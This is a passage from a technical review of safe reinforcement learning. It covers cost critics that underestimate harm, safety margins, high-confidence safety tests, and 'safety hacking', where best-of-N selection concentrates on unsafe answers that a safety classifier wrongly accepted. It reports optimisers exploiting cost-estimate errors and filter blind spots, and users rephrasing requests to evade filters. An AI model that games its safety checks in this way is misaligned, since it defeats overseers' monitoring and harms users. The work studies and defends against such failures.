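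Wu and colleagues also tested CAL on a real advertising platform, using 204.8 million bids over four weeks. The policy had to maximize what advertisers paid while giving each advertiser a promised return, and it could change only once a week. In the fourth week, advertisers paid more than twice as much under CAL as under the best of four other methods, so pessimism did not reduce reward relative to those methods. CAL also broke fewer promises, 17.3% compared with 19.5%.

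### Why critics can agree and be wrong

The upper estimate protects against errors that differ between critics but not against errors they share, because the standard deviation reflects only the differences. If six critics all put the cost of a route between 0.1 and 0.2 and the true cost is 5, the upper estimate is below 0.3 even with k = 2. Adding more critics measures their disagreement more accurately but does not reduce the error they share.

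The critics are likely to share errors because they have so much in common. If the data contain no collision on some route, every critic learns to predict a low cost for it. Wu and colleagues saw something like this on a button-pressing task with sparse costs, where the upper estimate did not exceed the true cost early in training. Gao and colleagues found that using the higher of two critics' estimates reduced the bias but did not remove it, and they attribute the remainder to correlation between the two networks. Li and colleagues warn that their method, which pools the predictions of all its critics for training, may suppress the differences between the critics on unfamiliar inputs.

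The same limit applies when an ensemble screens actions after training. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a safety filter that uses the highest of four critics' cost estimates, so that one low estimate cannot get an unsafe action accepted. If the critics' errors are independent, the highest estimate is on average 1.03σ above the true cost. The paper calls using the highest estimate a heuristic for states where the critics disagree a lot. It gives little protection when all four critics underestimate an action's cost.

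### A memory of unsafe states

Memory-driven Intrinsic Cost Estimation (MICE), the algorithm that Gao and colleagues propose, raises cost estimates near places where the agent has already incurred a cost. It stores the unsafe states from the previous round of training in compressed form. For each new state it finds the ten nearest stored states and computes an extra cost

c_I = √( Σ ξ/(l² + ξ) ),

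where l is the distance to a stored state and ξ is 0.001. Ten stored states at distance 0 give an extra cost of 3.2, ten at distance 0.1 give 0.95, and ten at distance 1 give 0.1. After rescaling, the algorithm adds β times this number to the critic's training target. It raises β when the critic is below the average cost measured on recent runs and lowers it when the critic is above, so the correction depends on observed costs as well as on the memory.

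With MICE, the estimates moved close to the measured costs. The robots in the speed-limit tasks stayed within budget throughout training and earned rewards similar to or better than those from the other methods. Using a constant in place of the extra cost lowered reward, and a constant of 5 led to more violations than a constant of 3. One likely reason is that a constant makes every state look more dangerous without helping the policy tell which states are dangerous.

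The theory offers less assurance than the experiments. Gao and colleagues prove that the true cost after an update is at most

d − I + √(2φ)·γ·ε_C/(1 − γ)²,

where I is the expected total of the extra costs, φ limits how far one update can move the policy, and ε_C is the largest expected cost advantage in any state. With the paper's settings of γ = 0.99 and φ = 0.01, the last term is about 1,400 times ε_C. If ε_C is only 0.1, the bound allows an excess of 140 on a budget of 25, before subtracting I. A separate proof that the critic converges to the right values requires the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often, including the dangerous ones.

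The agent must also incur a cost before MICE can warn it about similar states. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that this would be prohibitive in autonomous driving, and suggest initially filling the memory from existing data instead.

### Pessimism with a fixed dataset

Offline reinforcement learning uses only existing data, so training harms nobody. But because the agent never tries out its policy, it never discovers that it has underestimated a route's cost. *Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization* (Guo, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) combines several safeguards in an algorithm called DRCORL. The algorithm adds a term to the critic's loss that raises cost estimates for the policy's actions, and compares an ensemble's upper estimate with the budget. It also keeps the policy close to the behaviour in the data, using a generative model trained to imitate that behaviour.

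The table gives their results on four simulated running tasks as normalized reward, with normalized cost in brackets. A cost above 1 exceeds the limit. CPQ is an earlier pessimistic method, and BCQ-Lagrangian combines an offline algorithm with a Lagrange multiplier.

| Task | DRCORL | CPQ | BCQ-Lagrangian | Imitating the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.88 (0.89) | −1.01 (0.00) | 0.99 (8.40) | 0.99 (4.36) |
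| HalfCheetah | 0.86 (0.00) | 0.71 (14.7) | 1.06 (63.94) | 0.98 (19.04) |
| Hopper | 0.68 (0.79) | 0.57 (0.00) | 0.81 (14.92) | 0.76 (12.14) |
| Walker2D | 0.74 (0.30) | 0.08 (0.96) | 0.80 (0.07) | 0.78 (5.38) |

DRCORL met every limit and earned 0.04 to 0.12 less reward than policies that imitated the data. CPQ's results show that pessimism can produce a safe but useless policy, as on Ant, or fail to control cost, as on HalfCheetah, where CPQ incurred nearly 15 times the permitted cost. Because DRCORL combines several safeguards, we can't tell from the table how much the pessimistic critic contributed. Guo and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the learned policy's cost, but the bound starts from the cost of the behaviour in the data. Policies that imitated the data incurred 4 to 19 times the permitted cost, so the bound could not have certified any of the learned policies as safe.

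### What pessimism costs in reward

Pessimism reduces reward by ruling out safe policies with uncertain costs. It can also keep the agent from collecting the data that would show these policies are safe. Tightening the budget has similar drawbacks. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a small gridworld in which a risk-averse agent settled on a poor policy and never found the right solution. The paper proposes exploring with optimistic estimates of both reward and cost while keeping the cautious critic for the final policy. This method found better policies but does not guarantee safety during training.

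Driving tests by Li and colleagues show how far current methods are from meeting a strict cost limit. Their method uses critics that predict a range of possible total costs, and discards the lowest predictions during training to counter underestimation. They tested each trained policy on 2,000 episodes in three scenarios. At an unsignalled intersection, a Lagrangian version of SAC had 33 collisions, CAL had 23 and their method had 12. Each collision had a cost of 10 and the limit was 0.01, which allows about 2 collisions in 2,000 episodes if discounting is ignored. They chose this nearly zero limit as a stress test, and trained each policy only once.

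In the overtaking scenario, the new method had 99 collisions and a variant with optimistic exploration had 97. But the variant also ran out of time in 887 episodes, while the new method never did, so collision counts alone don't show how differently the two performed.

Some of the lost reward comes from being pessimistic about reward and cost separately. *COP-Q* (Li, Zanger et al., 2026) accounts for how errors in the two estimates vary together, which lets the algorithm be less pessimistic about reward while keeping a margin on cost. For problems with a budget, the cost margin is proportional to λ/√(1 + λ²), so it is zero when λ = 0. This makes sense for selection bias, because optimizing a policy with λ = 0 does not favor actions with low cost estimates. But a zero margin gives no protection when the cost estimate is too low for another reason, such as missing data.

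### Statistical artefact or exploitation

One could call this bias a statistical artefact, because the cost function is correct and omits no hazards, and a perfectly accurate critic would not have the bias. In the first example, the bias does not lead to a worse action, because all four actions have a true cost of 5.

The bias becomes exploitation when the policy favours underestimated actions because of their reward. Suppose the robot can take a safe route worth 6 points at no cost or one of ten short cuts, each worth 10 points at a true cost of 3, and λ is 2. With correct costs, each short cut is worth 10 − 2 × 3 = 4, so the robot takes the safe route. If the critic's estimates for the short cuts have independent errors with σ = 1, the lowest of the ten averages 1.46. That short cut appears to be worth 7.1 on average, so the robot usually takes it. With only one short cut, the apparent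 value would average 4 and the robot would usually take the safe route. Choosing among ten noisy estimates leads the robot to prefer a harmful action even though the errors are unbiased, which fits the definition of cost exploitation.

Unlike a hazard missing from the cost function, an underestimated cost can be corrected through experience. A robot that takes the short cut incurs the real cost, and the critic can learn from it. The policy may then move on to another underestimated route, but each correction leaves fewer of them. With a fixed dataset, the critic can't learn this way, and the final policy keeps exploiting whatever errors it has found. The simulator test described earlier can still catch these errors, because the cost function counts the harm.

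## Policies at the constraint limit and the use of safety margins

Wherever extra cost brings extra reward, the best permitted policy uses its whole budget, so even a small underestimate of the cost puts the true cost over the limit. The underestimate would matter less if the policy stayed well inside its budget, so designers usually add a safety margin by enforcing a limit lower than the real one.

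### Why the best policy uses the whole budget

Let π* be the policy with the highest reward among those within the budget d, and let λ* be the ideal multiplier. Because the duality gap is zero, J_R(π*) equals the highest value of the Lagrangian L(π, λ*) over all policies. That value is at least L(π*, λ*), so

J_R(π*) ≥ J_R(π*) − λ*(J_C(π*) − d).

This means that λ*(J_C(π*) − d) can't be negative. It can't be positive either, because λ* is at least 0 and π* is within the budget. Hence

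λ*(J_C(π*) − d) = 0.

By complementary slackness, either λ* is 0 and the constraint does not reduce the reward, or the policy's cost is exactly d.

Fan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) prove the second case in *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They assume that every policy with the highest possible reward is over budget. If a permitted policy has budget to spare, mixing in a little of one of these over-budget policies raises its reward and keeps it within the limit, so the best permitted policy must use the whole budget. In the loading yard, for example, a robot that takes the short cut on 40% of shifts can raise its reward from 7.6 to 8 points by taking it on half of them, which uses up the budget. The proof covers problems with finitely many states and actions, and it applies to a neural network only if the network can represent a best policy.

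Fan and colleagues also built an algorithm that raises the policy's cost when it is under the limit and lowers it when it is over. On a simulated navigation task, the algorithm earned more reward than the methods they compared it with and stayed closer to the limit. In practice, though, it can bring only the estimated cost to the limit.

Because the best policy's estimated cost equals the limit, a uniform underestimate of 3 on a budget of 25 leads to a true cost of 28, as with the cost critics above. If the policy with the highest reward overall had an estimated cost of only 15, the same error would leave its true cost at 18, still within the budget.

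Language models behave in the same way. In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) sampled several responses to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward minus λ times cost. The calibrated value of λ put the average cost, as measured by the cost model, at the limit. Lower values exceeded the limit, and higher values reduced helpfulness unnecessarily.

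### Selection among policies that pass an estimated limit

Selecting for low estimates biases an optimizer's comparison of whole policies, just as it biases a cost critic. Kim and Jang (2026) explain in *Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates* that keeping only the candidates whose estimated cost is within budget favours those whose cost was underestimated.

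Suppose ten policies have true costs of 21, 22 and so on up to 30, and reward rises with true cost. The budget is 25, and each cost estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 2. The optimizer picks the policy with the highest reward among those whose estimated cost is at most 25. The policy with a true cost of 27 passes only 16% of the time, but when it does, its reward is higher than that of every policy with a lower true cost. The optimizer picks an over-budget policy 47% of the time. The cost estimate for the chosen policy is on average 2.0 too low. With ten policies at each cost level, the chance of picking an over-budget policy rises to 99.8%.

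The effect in Kim and Jang's experiments was smaller. In a simulation of sepsis treatment, they limited the average number of treatments and added random errors of 15% to the estimates. A strategy chosen from 21 by estimated cost exceeded the limit 8.0% of the time, compared with 4.6% for one chosen from seven. Noise in the estimated benefit partly offset this by moving the choice away from strategies at the limit.

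Thind, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Selected-Risk Calibration for Feasibility at Returned Decisions*, measured how selection by an optimizer affects a safety margin. They trained models to predict whether an operating point for a chemical reactor or plant would meet a production requirement, and set a margin large enough to cover the model's error on about 90% of random operating points. At the points that an optimizer chose, the margin covered the error less than 90% of the time in 26 of 30 runs, and only 17% of the time in the worst run. Random points equally close to the limit had better coverage in almost every run, by 12 to 70 percentage points, so being near the limit does not explain the shortfall.

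They also prove that a margin's coverage of random points does not limit how often the chosen point is unsafe. In their example, a decision is a pair of numbers (u, v) between 0 and 1. The true constraint is u + v ≤ 1, but the model checks only v ≤ 1, so its error is u. If the objective rewards large u and large v, the optimizer chooses u = 1, where the error is greatest. Every margin smaller than 1 then fails, even one that covers 99% of random points.

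### How wide a margin should be

If sampling noise is the only source of error, engineers can calculate the margin. Suppose they estimate a policy's cost by averaging n test runs, and the cost varies between runs with standard deviation s. The estimate has a standard error of σ = s/√n. With s = 20 and n = 100, σ is 2. For a single policy chosen in advance, requiring the estimated cost to be at most d − 1.64σ keeps the chance of accepting the policy when its true cost exceeds d to at most 5%.

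With K candidates, the margin has to hold for all of them at once, because the optimizer may choose any one. A simple way to do this is to allow each candidate a 5%/K chance of error. With σ = 2, the margin is then 5.2 for 10 candidates, 6.6 for 100 and 7.8 for 1,000. Quadrupling the number of runs halves these margins.

Kim and Jang derive a version that does not assume normal errors. It concerns the probability that a strategy's cost exceeds the budget on a single run, which they estimate from n independent samples. With probability at least 1 − η, the estimates for all K strategies are within

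√( log(2K/η) / 2n )

of the truth. In their data from a trial of a phone app, with 349 participants, 17 strategies and η = 0.05, this comes to 0.10. To guarantee an overrun rate of at most 20%, they would have to accept only strategies with an estimated rate of 10% or less. A hundred times as many strategies would raise the allowance only to 0.13. However, the formula requires a finite list of candidates, and a neural network can represent far too many policies to list.

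### What a margin costs in reward

Let R(d) be the highest reward possible within budget d. If the designers tighten the budget by m, the Lagrangian gives

R(d − m) ≤ max over π of [ J_R(π) − λ*(J_C(π) − d + m) ] = R(d) − λ*m.

The margin therefore reduces reward by at least λ* × m, and usually by about that much when m is small. In the loading yard, λ* is 2 and the budget is 1. With a margin of 0.2, the robot can take the short cut on at most 40% of shifts, so its reward falls from 8 to 7.6, a loss of exactly 2 × 0.2.

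The loss in reward from a margin m also has an upper bound. Let ζ be the gap between the budget and the cost of the lowest-cost policy. Designers can meet the tightened limit by running the lowest-cost policy for a fraction m/ζ of the time and the best policy for the rest. The loss is therefore at most m/ζ times the difference in reward between these two policies. In the yard, ζ is 1 and the difference is 2, so a margin of 0.2 again reduces reward by at most 0.4. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Linear Constrained MDPs with a Generative Model* (2025) uses a related bound, λ* ≤ 1/(ζ(1 − γ)), for rewards between 0 and 1.

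A safety margin reduces performance more when the limit is close to the lowest achievable value. *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (2026) describes a problem in which the average overshoot of a controlled system must stay under a limit. Lowering that limit from 2 cm to 0.5 cm raised λ* from 0.11 to 6.04, so a small extra margin reduced performance about 55 times as much at the tighter limit. The lowest achievable average was about 0.44 cm, so the margin at the 0.5 cm limit could be at most 0.06 cm.

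Limiting how often the cost exceeds the budget, rather than limiting the average cost, can reduce performance even more. In the sepsis simulation with a budget of 12 treatments, restricting overruns to at most 20% of cases lowered survival by 26.6 percentage points compared with the best strategy that stayed within budget on average. Restricting them to at most 2% of cases lowered it by 46.4 points.

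Better statistics can't remove the trade-off entirely. *Empirical Welfare Maximization with Constraints* (Sun, 2021) studies eligibility rules for welfare programmes whose cost has to be estimated. It proves that, over a sufficiently varied range of populations, no method can guarantee both the highest affordable benefit and a cost within budget, even with very large samples. Comparing the estimated cost directly with the budget can fail to achieve either. Tightening the limit restores the budget guarantee but can reduce the benefit. When Sun applied a tightened limit to health insurance in Oregon, the selected rule covered fewer people than the existing one.

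### Pessimism with a known safe policy

Some algorithms build the margin into learning itself. The strongest guarantees are for tabular problems, which have few enough states and actions for the algorithm to keep separate statistics for each combination. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, give the algorithm a safe policy to start from and tell it that policy's cost, which must be strictly below the limit. Their algorithm, OptPess-LP, adds a surcharge to the estimated cost of each action:

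(1 + H·S) × √(Z/N).

Here H is the number of steps in an episode, S is the number of states, N is the number of times the agent has tried the action in that state at that step, and Z is a logarithmic term that depends on the required confidence. The amount added to the estimated cost covers errors in predicting the next state as well as errors in the cost estimate itself.

The algorithm runs the safe policy until that policy's surcharged cost is less than halfway from its true cost to the limit. It then picks the policy with the highest optimistic reward estimate among those whose surcharged cost is within the limit. With high probability, every policy it runs, including during learning, meets the limit on expected cost. The total reward lost grows with the square root of the number of episodes and is larger when the safe policy's cost is close to the limit.

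The surcharge shrinks slowly. With 10 states, 4 actions, 20 steps per episode, a billion episodes and 95% confidence, an action needs about 140 million trials before its surcharge falls below 0.1. The guarantee is therefore more useful as proof that safe learning is possible than as a practical method.

*Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2026) uses a safe policy in another way, by mixing it with a new policy whose cost has a known upper bound. If the safe policy costs 5, the upper bound is 35 and the budget is 25, the agent can run the new policy in two-thirds of episodes. The average cost is then at most 25, although the episodes with the new policy may well cost more.

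Sometimes only the final policy has to be safe. Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, deliberately underestimate costs to encourage exploration and compensate by tightening the budget. Ignoring constants and logarithms, ruling out violations in the final policy takes H²/ζ² times as many episodes as allowing small ones. With 20 steps per episode (H) and room of 2 under the budget (ζ), this is 100 times as many. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) sets the margin to εζ/32, where ε is the reward that the designers are willing to lose. If rewards per step lie between 0 and 1, this margin lowers the reward by at most ε/32, by the upper bound above.

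All these guarantees require the observed costs to be correct on average. If a robot's sensor never registers some collisions, more trials make the estimated cost more precise, but it remains too low.

### High-confidence safety tests

Another approach is to test the finished policy on data that training never used. Thomas and colleagues introduced the Seldonian framework for this in 2019. Designers choose a measure of unsafe behaviour, g, which is positive when a policy is unsafe, and a tolerated failure probability, δ. The algorithm has to satisfy

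Pr( g(returned policy) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − δ.

A Seldonian algorithm trains a candidate policy on one part of the data and uses the rest to calculate an upper confidence bound on g, where g ≤ 0 means the policy satisfies the constraint. If the bound is at most 0, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the designers can keep their existing policy.

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, apply this to language models. Their method, HC-RLHF, uses a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harmfulness, both learned from human comparisons. During training, it requires the average cost plus a multiple of the standard deviation to stay below the limit, which makes the candidate more likely to pass the later test. The test uses m held-out prompts, and the candidate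 passes if

average cost + t × s/√m ≤ limit,

where s is the standard deviation of the cost and t comes from Student's t-distribution. The algorithm can release an unsafe model only if this upper bound falls below the true average, which happens with probability at most δ.

The proof assumes that the held-out prompts are independent, that their average cost is normally distributed, and that users will send the same mix of prompts after release. The normality assumption is reasonable with thousands of prompts. The assumption about the mix of prompts is less reasonable, and Chittepu and colleagues note that users may rephrase harmful requests to evade detection.

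In 30 runs of the whole procedure with δ = 0.1, HC-RLHF never returned an unsafe model. This is weak evidence for the guarantee, since a true failure rate of 9.5% would produce 30 successes in a row about 5% of the time. Every candidate model also passed the safety test, so the trials did not show whether the test catches unsafe models. In single runs at five different limits, HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF, the method it extends, missed the two strictest. The stricter constraint did not make the model less helpful. GPT-4 judged HC-RLHF's responses more helpful than Safe RLHF's in 55% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%.

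The split protects against selection only if the developers do not keep testing new models until one passes. If they train ten unsafe models and test each on fresh data with δ = 0.1, the chance that at least one passes can be as high as 65%. Thind and colleagues allow for this by dividing the permitted error among all 40 margins in their study. They also use a simulator to check the true constraint, whereas HC-RLHF checks the cost model's score. A margin passes if at most 19 of 300 newly chosen decisions are unsafe. When they retested 22 passing margins and 8 failing ones, the passing margins had violation rates of at most 5% and the failing ones had rates of 13% to 20%. Tuning and certifying one margin took 1,800 simulator calls, and changing the optimizer or objectives would require a new certificate.

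### Errors that a margin does not cover

A safety margin works when the error in the cost estimate has a known bound. If the estimate is never more than m too low for any policy that training could return, then every policy with an estimated cost of at most d − m has a true cost within the limit d. If the error can exceed m, this guarantee no longer holds, and violations can rise quickly as the error grows. When Kim and Jang made their cost estimates systematically too low, their cautious rule never broke the limit on average cost with an underestimate of 10%, but broke it 0.7% of the time at 30%, 9.2% at 40% and 33.1% at 50%.

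If the cost function leaves out a harm, adding a margin can increase the true cost. Suppose the yard robot has no bumper sensor on its left side, and a third route along a wall earns 7 points with an average of 3 unregistered bumps. The wall route has a measured cost of 0, so the robot prefers it to the fence route, which earns 6. With a budget of 1, the best mixture uses the wall route and the short cut equally, for a measured cost of 1 and a true cost of 2.5. With a margin of 0.5, the robot takes the wall route on 75% of shifts. The measured cost falls to 0.5, but the true cost rises to 2.75, because each shift moved to the wall replaces 2 registered bumps with 3 unregistered ones.

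A safety margin can also lose part of its effect, because the optimizer may meet the tighter limit partly by finding larger errors. If half of every reduction in estimated cost comes from larger errors, removing a true excess of 3 takes a margin of 6. Thind and colleagues found that raising the intended coverage from 90% to 99% was enough for one type of model, but made the chosen decisions 20% to 26% worse on their objective. For a neural network, coverage of the chosen decisions still fell 3 to 23 percentage points short.

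A safety margin wider than the gap between the limit and the lowest estimated cost leaves no feasible policy. In the earlier example with three policies and a budget of 10, the margin of 21 needed to cover policy B's error would have ruled out all three. Even a margin sized correctly for noise can rule out every policy. In the example with ten policies whose costs range from 21 to 30, a margin of 5.2 rejects all of them more than half the time, although five are within budget.

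In this situation, the basic Lagrangian method keeps raising λ because the estimated cost stays above the tightened limit, and the preference for actions with underestimated costs grows with λ. OptPess-LP avoids the problem by falling back on its known safe policy, and a Seldonian algorithm has the option of returning no policy. More data may then allow a narrower margin, but only if the error came from sampling noise.

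## Blind spots of learned safety classifiers under selection

A safety margin helps when the cost estimate is a number with limited error. But many learned cost models are classifiers, which accept or reject each answer from a language model or each action a robot proposes. Developers usually test a classifier on a fixed set of examples and report its average accuracy. An optimizer that chooses among the accepted cases can concentrate on the few that the classifier wrongly accepted, so high average accuracy does not mean the chosen case is likely to be safe.

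Suppose that out of every 1,000 answers a language model gives to some prompt, the classifier correctly accepts 390, correctly rejects 600 and wrongly accepts 10 unsafe ones, so it is right 99% of the time. If the system returns a random accepted answer, that answer is unsafe 2.5% of the time (10 out of 400). If the system returns the accepted answer with the highest reward, the chance that it is unsafe depends on how the rewards of the 10 unsafe answers compare with those of the 390 safe ones, and can approach 100%.

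Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, distinguish contamination from amplification. Contamination is the presence of missed violations among the accepted answers, here 2.5%. Amplification is the further increase in these violations from maximizing reward. A better classifier reduces contamination, but amplification also depends on the reward.

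### Best-of-N sampling with a safety filter

Best-of-N sampling is a simple way to get better answers from a language model without retraining it. The system draws N answers to a prompt, scores each with a learned reward model and returns the highest-scoring one. In the version that Wachi and colleagues study, the system first discards every answer that a safety model scores below a threshold b. If no answer passes, the system abstains.

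For a given prompt, let g*(y) be 1 if answer y is truly safe and 0 if it is not, and let ĝ(y) be its safety score, between 0 and 1. The accepted answers form two sets:

A = { y : g*(y) = 1 and ĝ(y) ≥ b }

B = { y : g*(y) = 0 and ĝ(y) ≥ b }

Safety hacking occurs when the system returns an answer in B. This definition is slightly broader than cost exploitation because it includes missed violations that random selection would also have returned.

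Replacing the filter with a penalty does not avoid the problem. In the method of Chittepu and colleagues, for example, a missed violation has a low learned cost, so its penalty is small.

### How a rare error becomes a likely choice

Let Ψ_A(t) be the probability that a single draw is a safe accepted answer with a learned reward above t, and let Ψ_B(t) be the same for unsafe accepted answers. For any t and s, Wachi and colleagues prove that the probability of safety hacking is at least

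(1 − Ψ_A(t))^N − (1 − Ψ_A(t) − Ψ_B(t))^N

and at most

1 − (1 − Ψ_B(s))^N + (1 − Ψ_A(s) − Ψ_B(s))^N.

The lower bound is the chance that at least one unsafe accepted answer scores above t and no safe one does, so the system must return an unsafe answer. The upper bound excludes cases where at least one safe answer scores above s and no unsafe one does, since the system then returns a safe answer. For example, if no safe answer can score above t and 1% of draws are unsafe accepted answers that score above t, the probability of hacking is at least 63% with 100 draws and 99% with 500.

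What happens as N grows depends on the upper tails of the two reward distributions, meaning how often each kind of answer gets an extremely high score. Hacking becomes certain in the limit if there are thresholds t_N, one for each N, such that

N·Ψ_A(t_N) → 0 and N·Ψ_B(t_N) → ∞.

N·Ψ_A(t_N) is the expected number of safe accepted answers above the threshold among N draws. The condition therefore requires a rising threshold that eventually excludes nearly all the safe answers while more and more unsafe ones exceed it. If the reward model's errors have normal tails and true rewards are bounded, the condition holds whenever the errors have a larger standard deviation on unsafe accepted answers than on safe ones, however rare the unsafe answers are.

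Wachi and colleagues also construct a case in which the average errors are tiny. The model can give only two answers, a safe one with probability 1 − ε and an unsafe one with probability ε. The classifier accepts both, and the reward model scores the unsafe answer slightly higher. The system then returns the unsafe answer whenever it appears among the N draws, which happens with probability

1 − (1 − ε)^N.

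If the classifier's error rate is ε, about 1/ε draws make an unsafe answer likely, and (1/ε)·log(1/δ) draws raise its probability to at least 1 − δ. With ε = 0.001, the classifier is right 99.9% of the time, yet 3,000 draws produce at least one unsafe answer 95% of the time. The root-mean-square errors of both the safety model and the reward model are proportional to √ε as ε shrinks, so no accuracy short of perfection rules out hacking for every number of draws N.

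This is also the worst case for a given ε. The system can return a missed violation only if it draws one, so the probability of hacking is at most Nε, whatever the reward model. If missed violations make up at most one draw in 10,000, a system that draws 100 answers returns an unsafe one at most 1% of the time. Developers could use this bound to limit N, but they would need to know ε for the prompts users send, including those designed to get past the filter.

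In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) proved a related result for reward models without a safety filter. If the reward model's root-mean-square error on the base model's answers is ε, the loss in true reward from best-of-N can grow as ε√N. Best-of-N can make any answer up to N times as likely as under the base model, so it can make rare answers with large reward errors much more likely. Drawing more answers also raises the chance that a good one is among them. In tests on school maths problems, accuracy accordingly rose and then fell as N increased.

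### A toy problem with one missed violation in a hundred

Wachi and colleagues simulated a problem with the proportions used above, where 39% of answers are safe and accepted, 1% are missed violations and 60% are correctly rejected. The true reward is 0.8 for safe accepted answers and 0.2 for missed violations. The learned reward is the true reward plus normally distributed noise, with a standard deviation of 0.2 for safe answers and 1.0 for missed violations.

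Raising N from 1 to 8,192 increased the share of returned answers that were unsafe from 2.3% to 99.96% and reduced the average true reward from 0.786 to 0.200. This happened because the noise for missed violations is five times as large as for safe accepted answers. Among 8,192 draws, there are about 3,200 safe accepted answers, and their highest learned reward averages about 1.5. There are only about 80 missed violations, but their highest learned reward averages about 2.6.

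Several controls support this explanation. When the system chose at random among the accepted answers, the unsafe share stayed near its starting level, so drawing more answers was not harmful in itself. When both kinds of answer had the same noise, the hacking rate fell to zero by N = 32 because the safe answers had a higher true reward. When the noise for missed violations had a standard deviation of 0.6, the hacking rate was 69.7% at N = 8,192.

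### The same filter with two reward models

For a more realistic test, Wachi and colleagues used 714 prompts from three collections designed to elicit harmful answers. They generated 256 answers to each prompt with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open language model, and kept those that Llama Guard 3, a widely used safety classifier, gave a safety score of at least 0.95. They then ranked the remaining answers with a reward model called Beaver and used a different classifier, from the HarmBench test suite, as a proxy for true safety.

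Among cases where the system returned an answer, the hacking rate rose from 9.1% at N = 1 to 13.4% at N = 256. About two-thirds of the final rate was present before any selection, so contamination was a larger problem than amplification in this experiment, although only amplification grew with N.

The system can return an unsafe answer because only unsafe answers passed the filter, or because the best unsafe answer that passed had a higher reward than the best safe one. Drawing more answers made the first case less likely. At N = 256, the first case accounted for 1.6% of returned answers and the second for another 11.7%.

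Wachi and colleagues then replaced Beaver with another reward model, Skywork, and kept the answers, the filter's decisions and the safety labels the same. The hacking rate fell with N, reaching 6.8% at N = 256. Cases in which every accepted answer was unsafe still made up 1.6%, but those in which an unsafe answer outscored a safe one fell from 11.7% to 5.3%. Beaver gave extremely high scores to unsafe accepted answers more often than to safe ones, and Skywork did the opposite.

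The reversal means that nobody can certify a safety filter for this use without also specifying the reward model. Developers who replace the reward model to get better answers might change the system's safety without touching the filter. The Safe RLHF project trained Beaver on judgements of helpfulness alone, so Beaver may give higher scores to answers that comply with a harmful request. This could explain the difference, but the experiment did not test it. The fall under Skywork might not continue at larger N, because rarer answers with even higher scores could reverse the trend again.

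When ShieldGemma, another safety classifier, replaced Llama Guard and Beaver as the reward model, the hacking rate rose from 12.1% to 14.8% as the number of answers drawn (N) grew. This increase is modest given standard errors of 1.0 and 1.3 percentage points. However, abstentions also fell from 14.2% to 1.3% of cases, because the filter is less likely to reject every answer when more are drawn. Abstaining protects the user, and if abstentions are counted as safe, the share of unsafe answers rose from roughly 10% to 15%.

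All these rates depend on the HarmBench classifier, which makes mistakes. If it labels some harmless answers as unsafe and a reward model favours those answers, part of the measured amplification is not real. These mistakes can also distort the comparison between Beaver and Skywork, because the two models may favour different mislabelled answers.

### Limiting how strongly the system selects

One remedy is to stop the system from concentrating too heavily on a few answers. Let π₀ be the base model's distribution over accepted answers, and let π be the distribution of the answers that the system returns. The coverage coefficient is

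C = Σ π(y)²/π₀(y),

summed over all accepted answers. It equals 1 if the system chooses at random, and k if it returns only answers from the top 1/k of the distribution, at random. Let κ be the contamination, the probability that a random accepted answer is unsafe. Wachi and colleagues prove that the hacking probability differs from κ by at most

√( (C − 1)·κ·(1 − κ) ).

This bound does not depend on N, so drawing more answers cannot make hacking certain if C stays limited. With κ = 1% and C = 2, the hacking probability is at most 11%.

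Constrained pessimistic sampling (cPes) is a way of keeping C small. It adapts a method that Huang and colleagues developed for reward models, whose guarantee does not get worse as N grows. After filtering, cPes clips the learned rewards to a fixed range and gives each accepted answer the weight

max(0, (r − λ)/β),

where r is the clipped reward and λ is a number chosen so that the weights average 1. (This λ is unrelated to the penalty on cost.) The system then picks an answer at random in proportion to the weights. For example, if four accepted answers have rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 and β is 1, cPes returns them with probabilities of 0%, 8%, 33% and 58%. With β = 4, the probabilities are 16%, 22%, 28% and 34%. If the clipped rewards span a range R, C is at most 1 + R/β.

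In the toy problem with β = 1, cPes kept the hacking rate between 1.5% and 2.4% at every N. The bound allows up to 34% in this setting, so it was very loose. Smaller values of β make selection sharper and hacking more common. With β = 0.02, the hacking rate at N = 8,192 was 15%.

cPes cannot remove contamination, because it has no information about which accepted answers are unsafe. Even with C = 1, when the reward has no influence at all, the system still returns an unsafe answer with probability κ. Only a better filter reduces κ.

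The bound on selection can also prevent a good reward model from steering the system away from missed violations. With Skywork at N = 256, cPes had a hacking rate of 8.7%, compared with 6.8% for plain best-of-N. Developers who know that their reward model ranks safe answers higher would do better without cPes, but knowing this requires reliable safety labels for the highest-scoring answers.

Experiments with simulated robots also gave mixed results. In the study of robot verifiers described earlier, Khattar, Liu and colleagues tested a robot controller on 60 cases. With a perfect verifier, choosing among 75 candidate actions instead of taking the first one cut the share of runs with a safety violation from 10.3% to 4.5%. With faulty verifiers, that share fell only to 9.1% on average, so the verifiers' errors eliminated about four-fifths of the safety benefit.

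The rule of never choosing an action predicted to be unsafe still led to an unsafe action in 95 decisions with 5 candidates and in 161 decisions with 75. The count for 5 candidates leaves out 268 decisions in which all of the first five were predicted to be unsafe, and this may explain some of the increase.

Picking at random with a preference for high scores, much as cPes does, reduced violations from 7.8% to 5.2% when the verifier's simulated arm responded too weakly to commands, but only from 9.8% to 8.2% when the verifier had the wrong positions for objects. Refitting the weights on safety and task progress increased violations for two of the three kinds of error. With wrong positions, the fitted weight on safety was zero, which suggests that the safety predictions had become too noisy to be useful.

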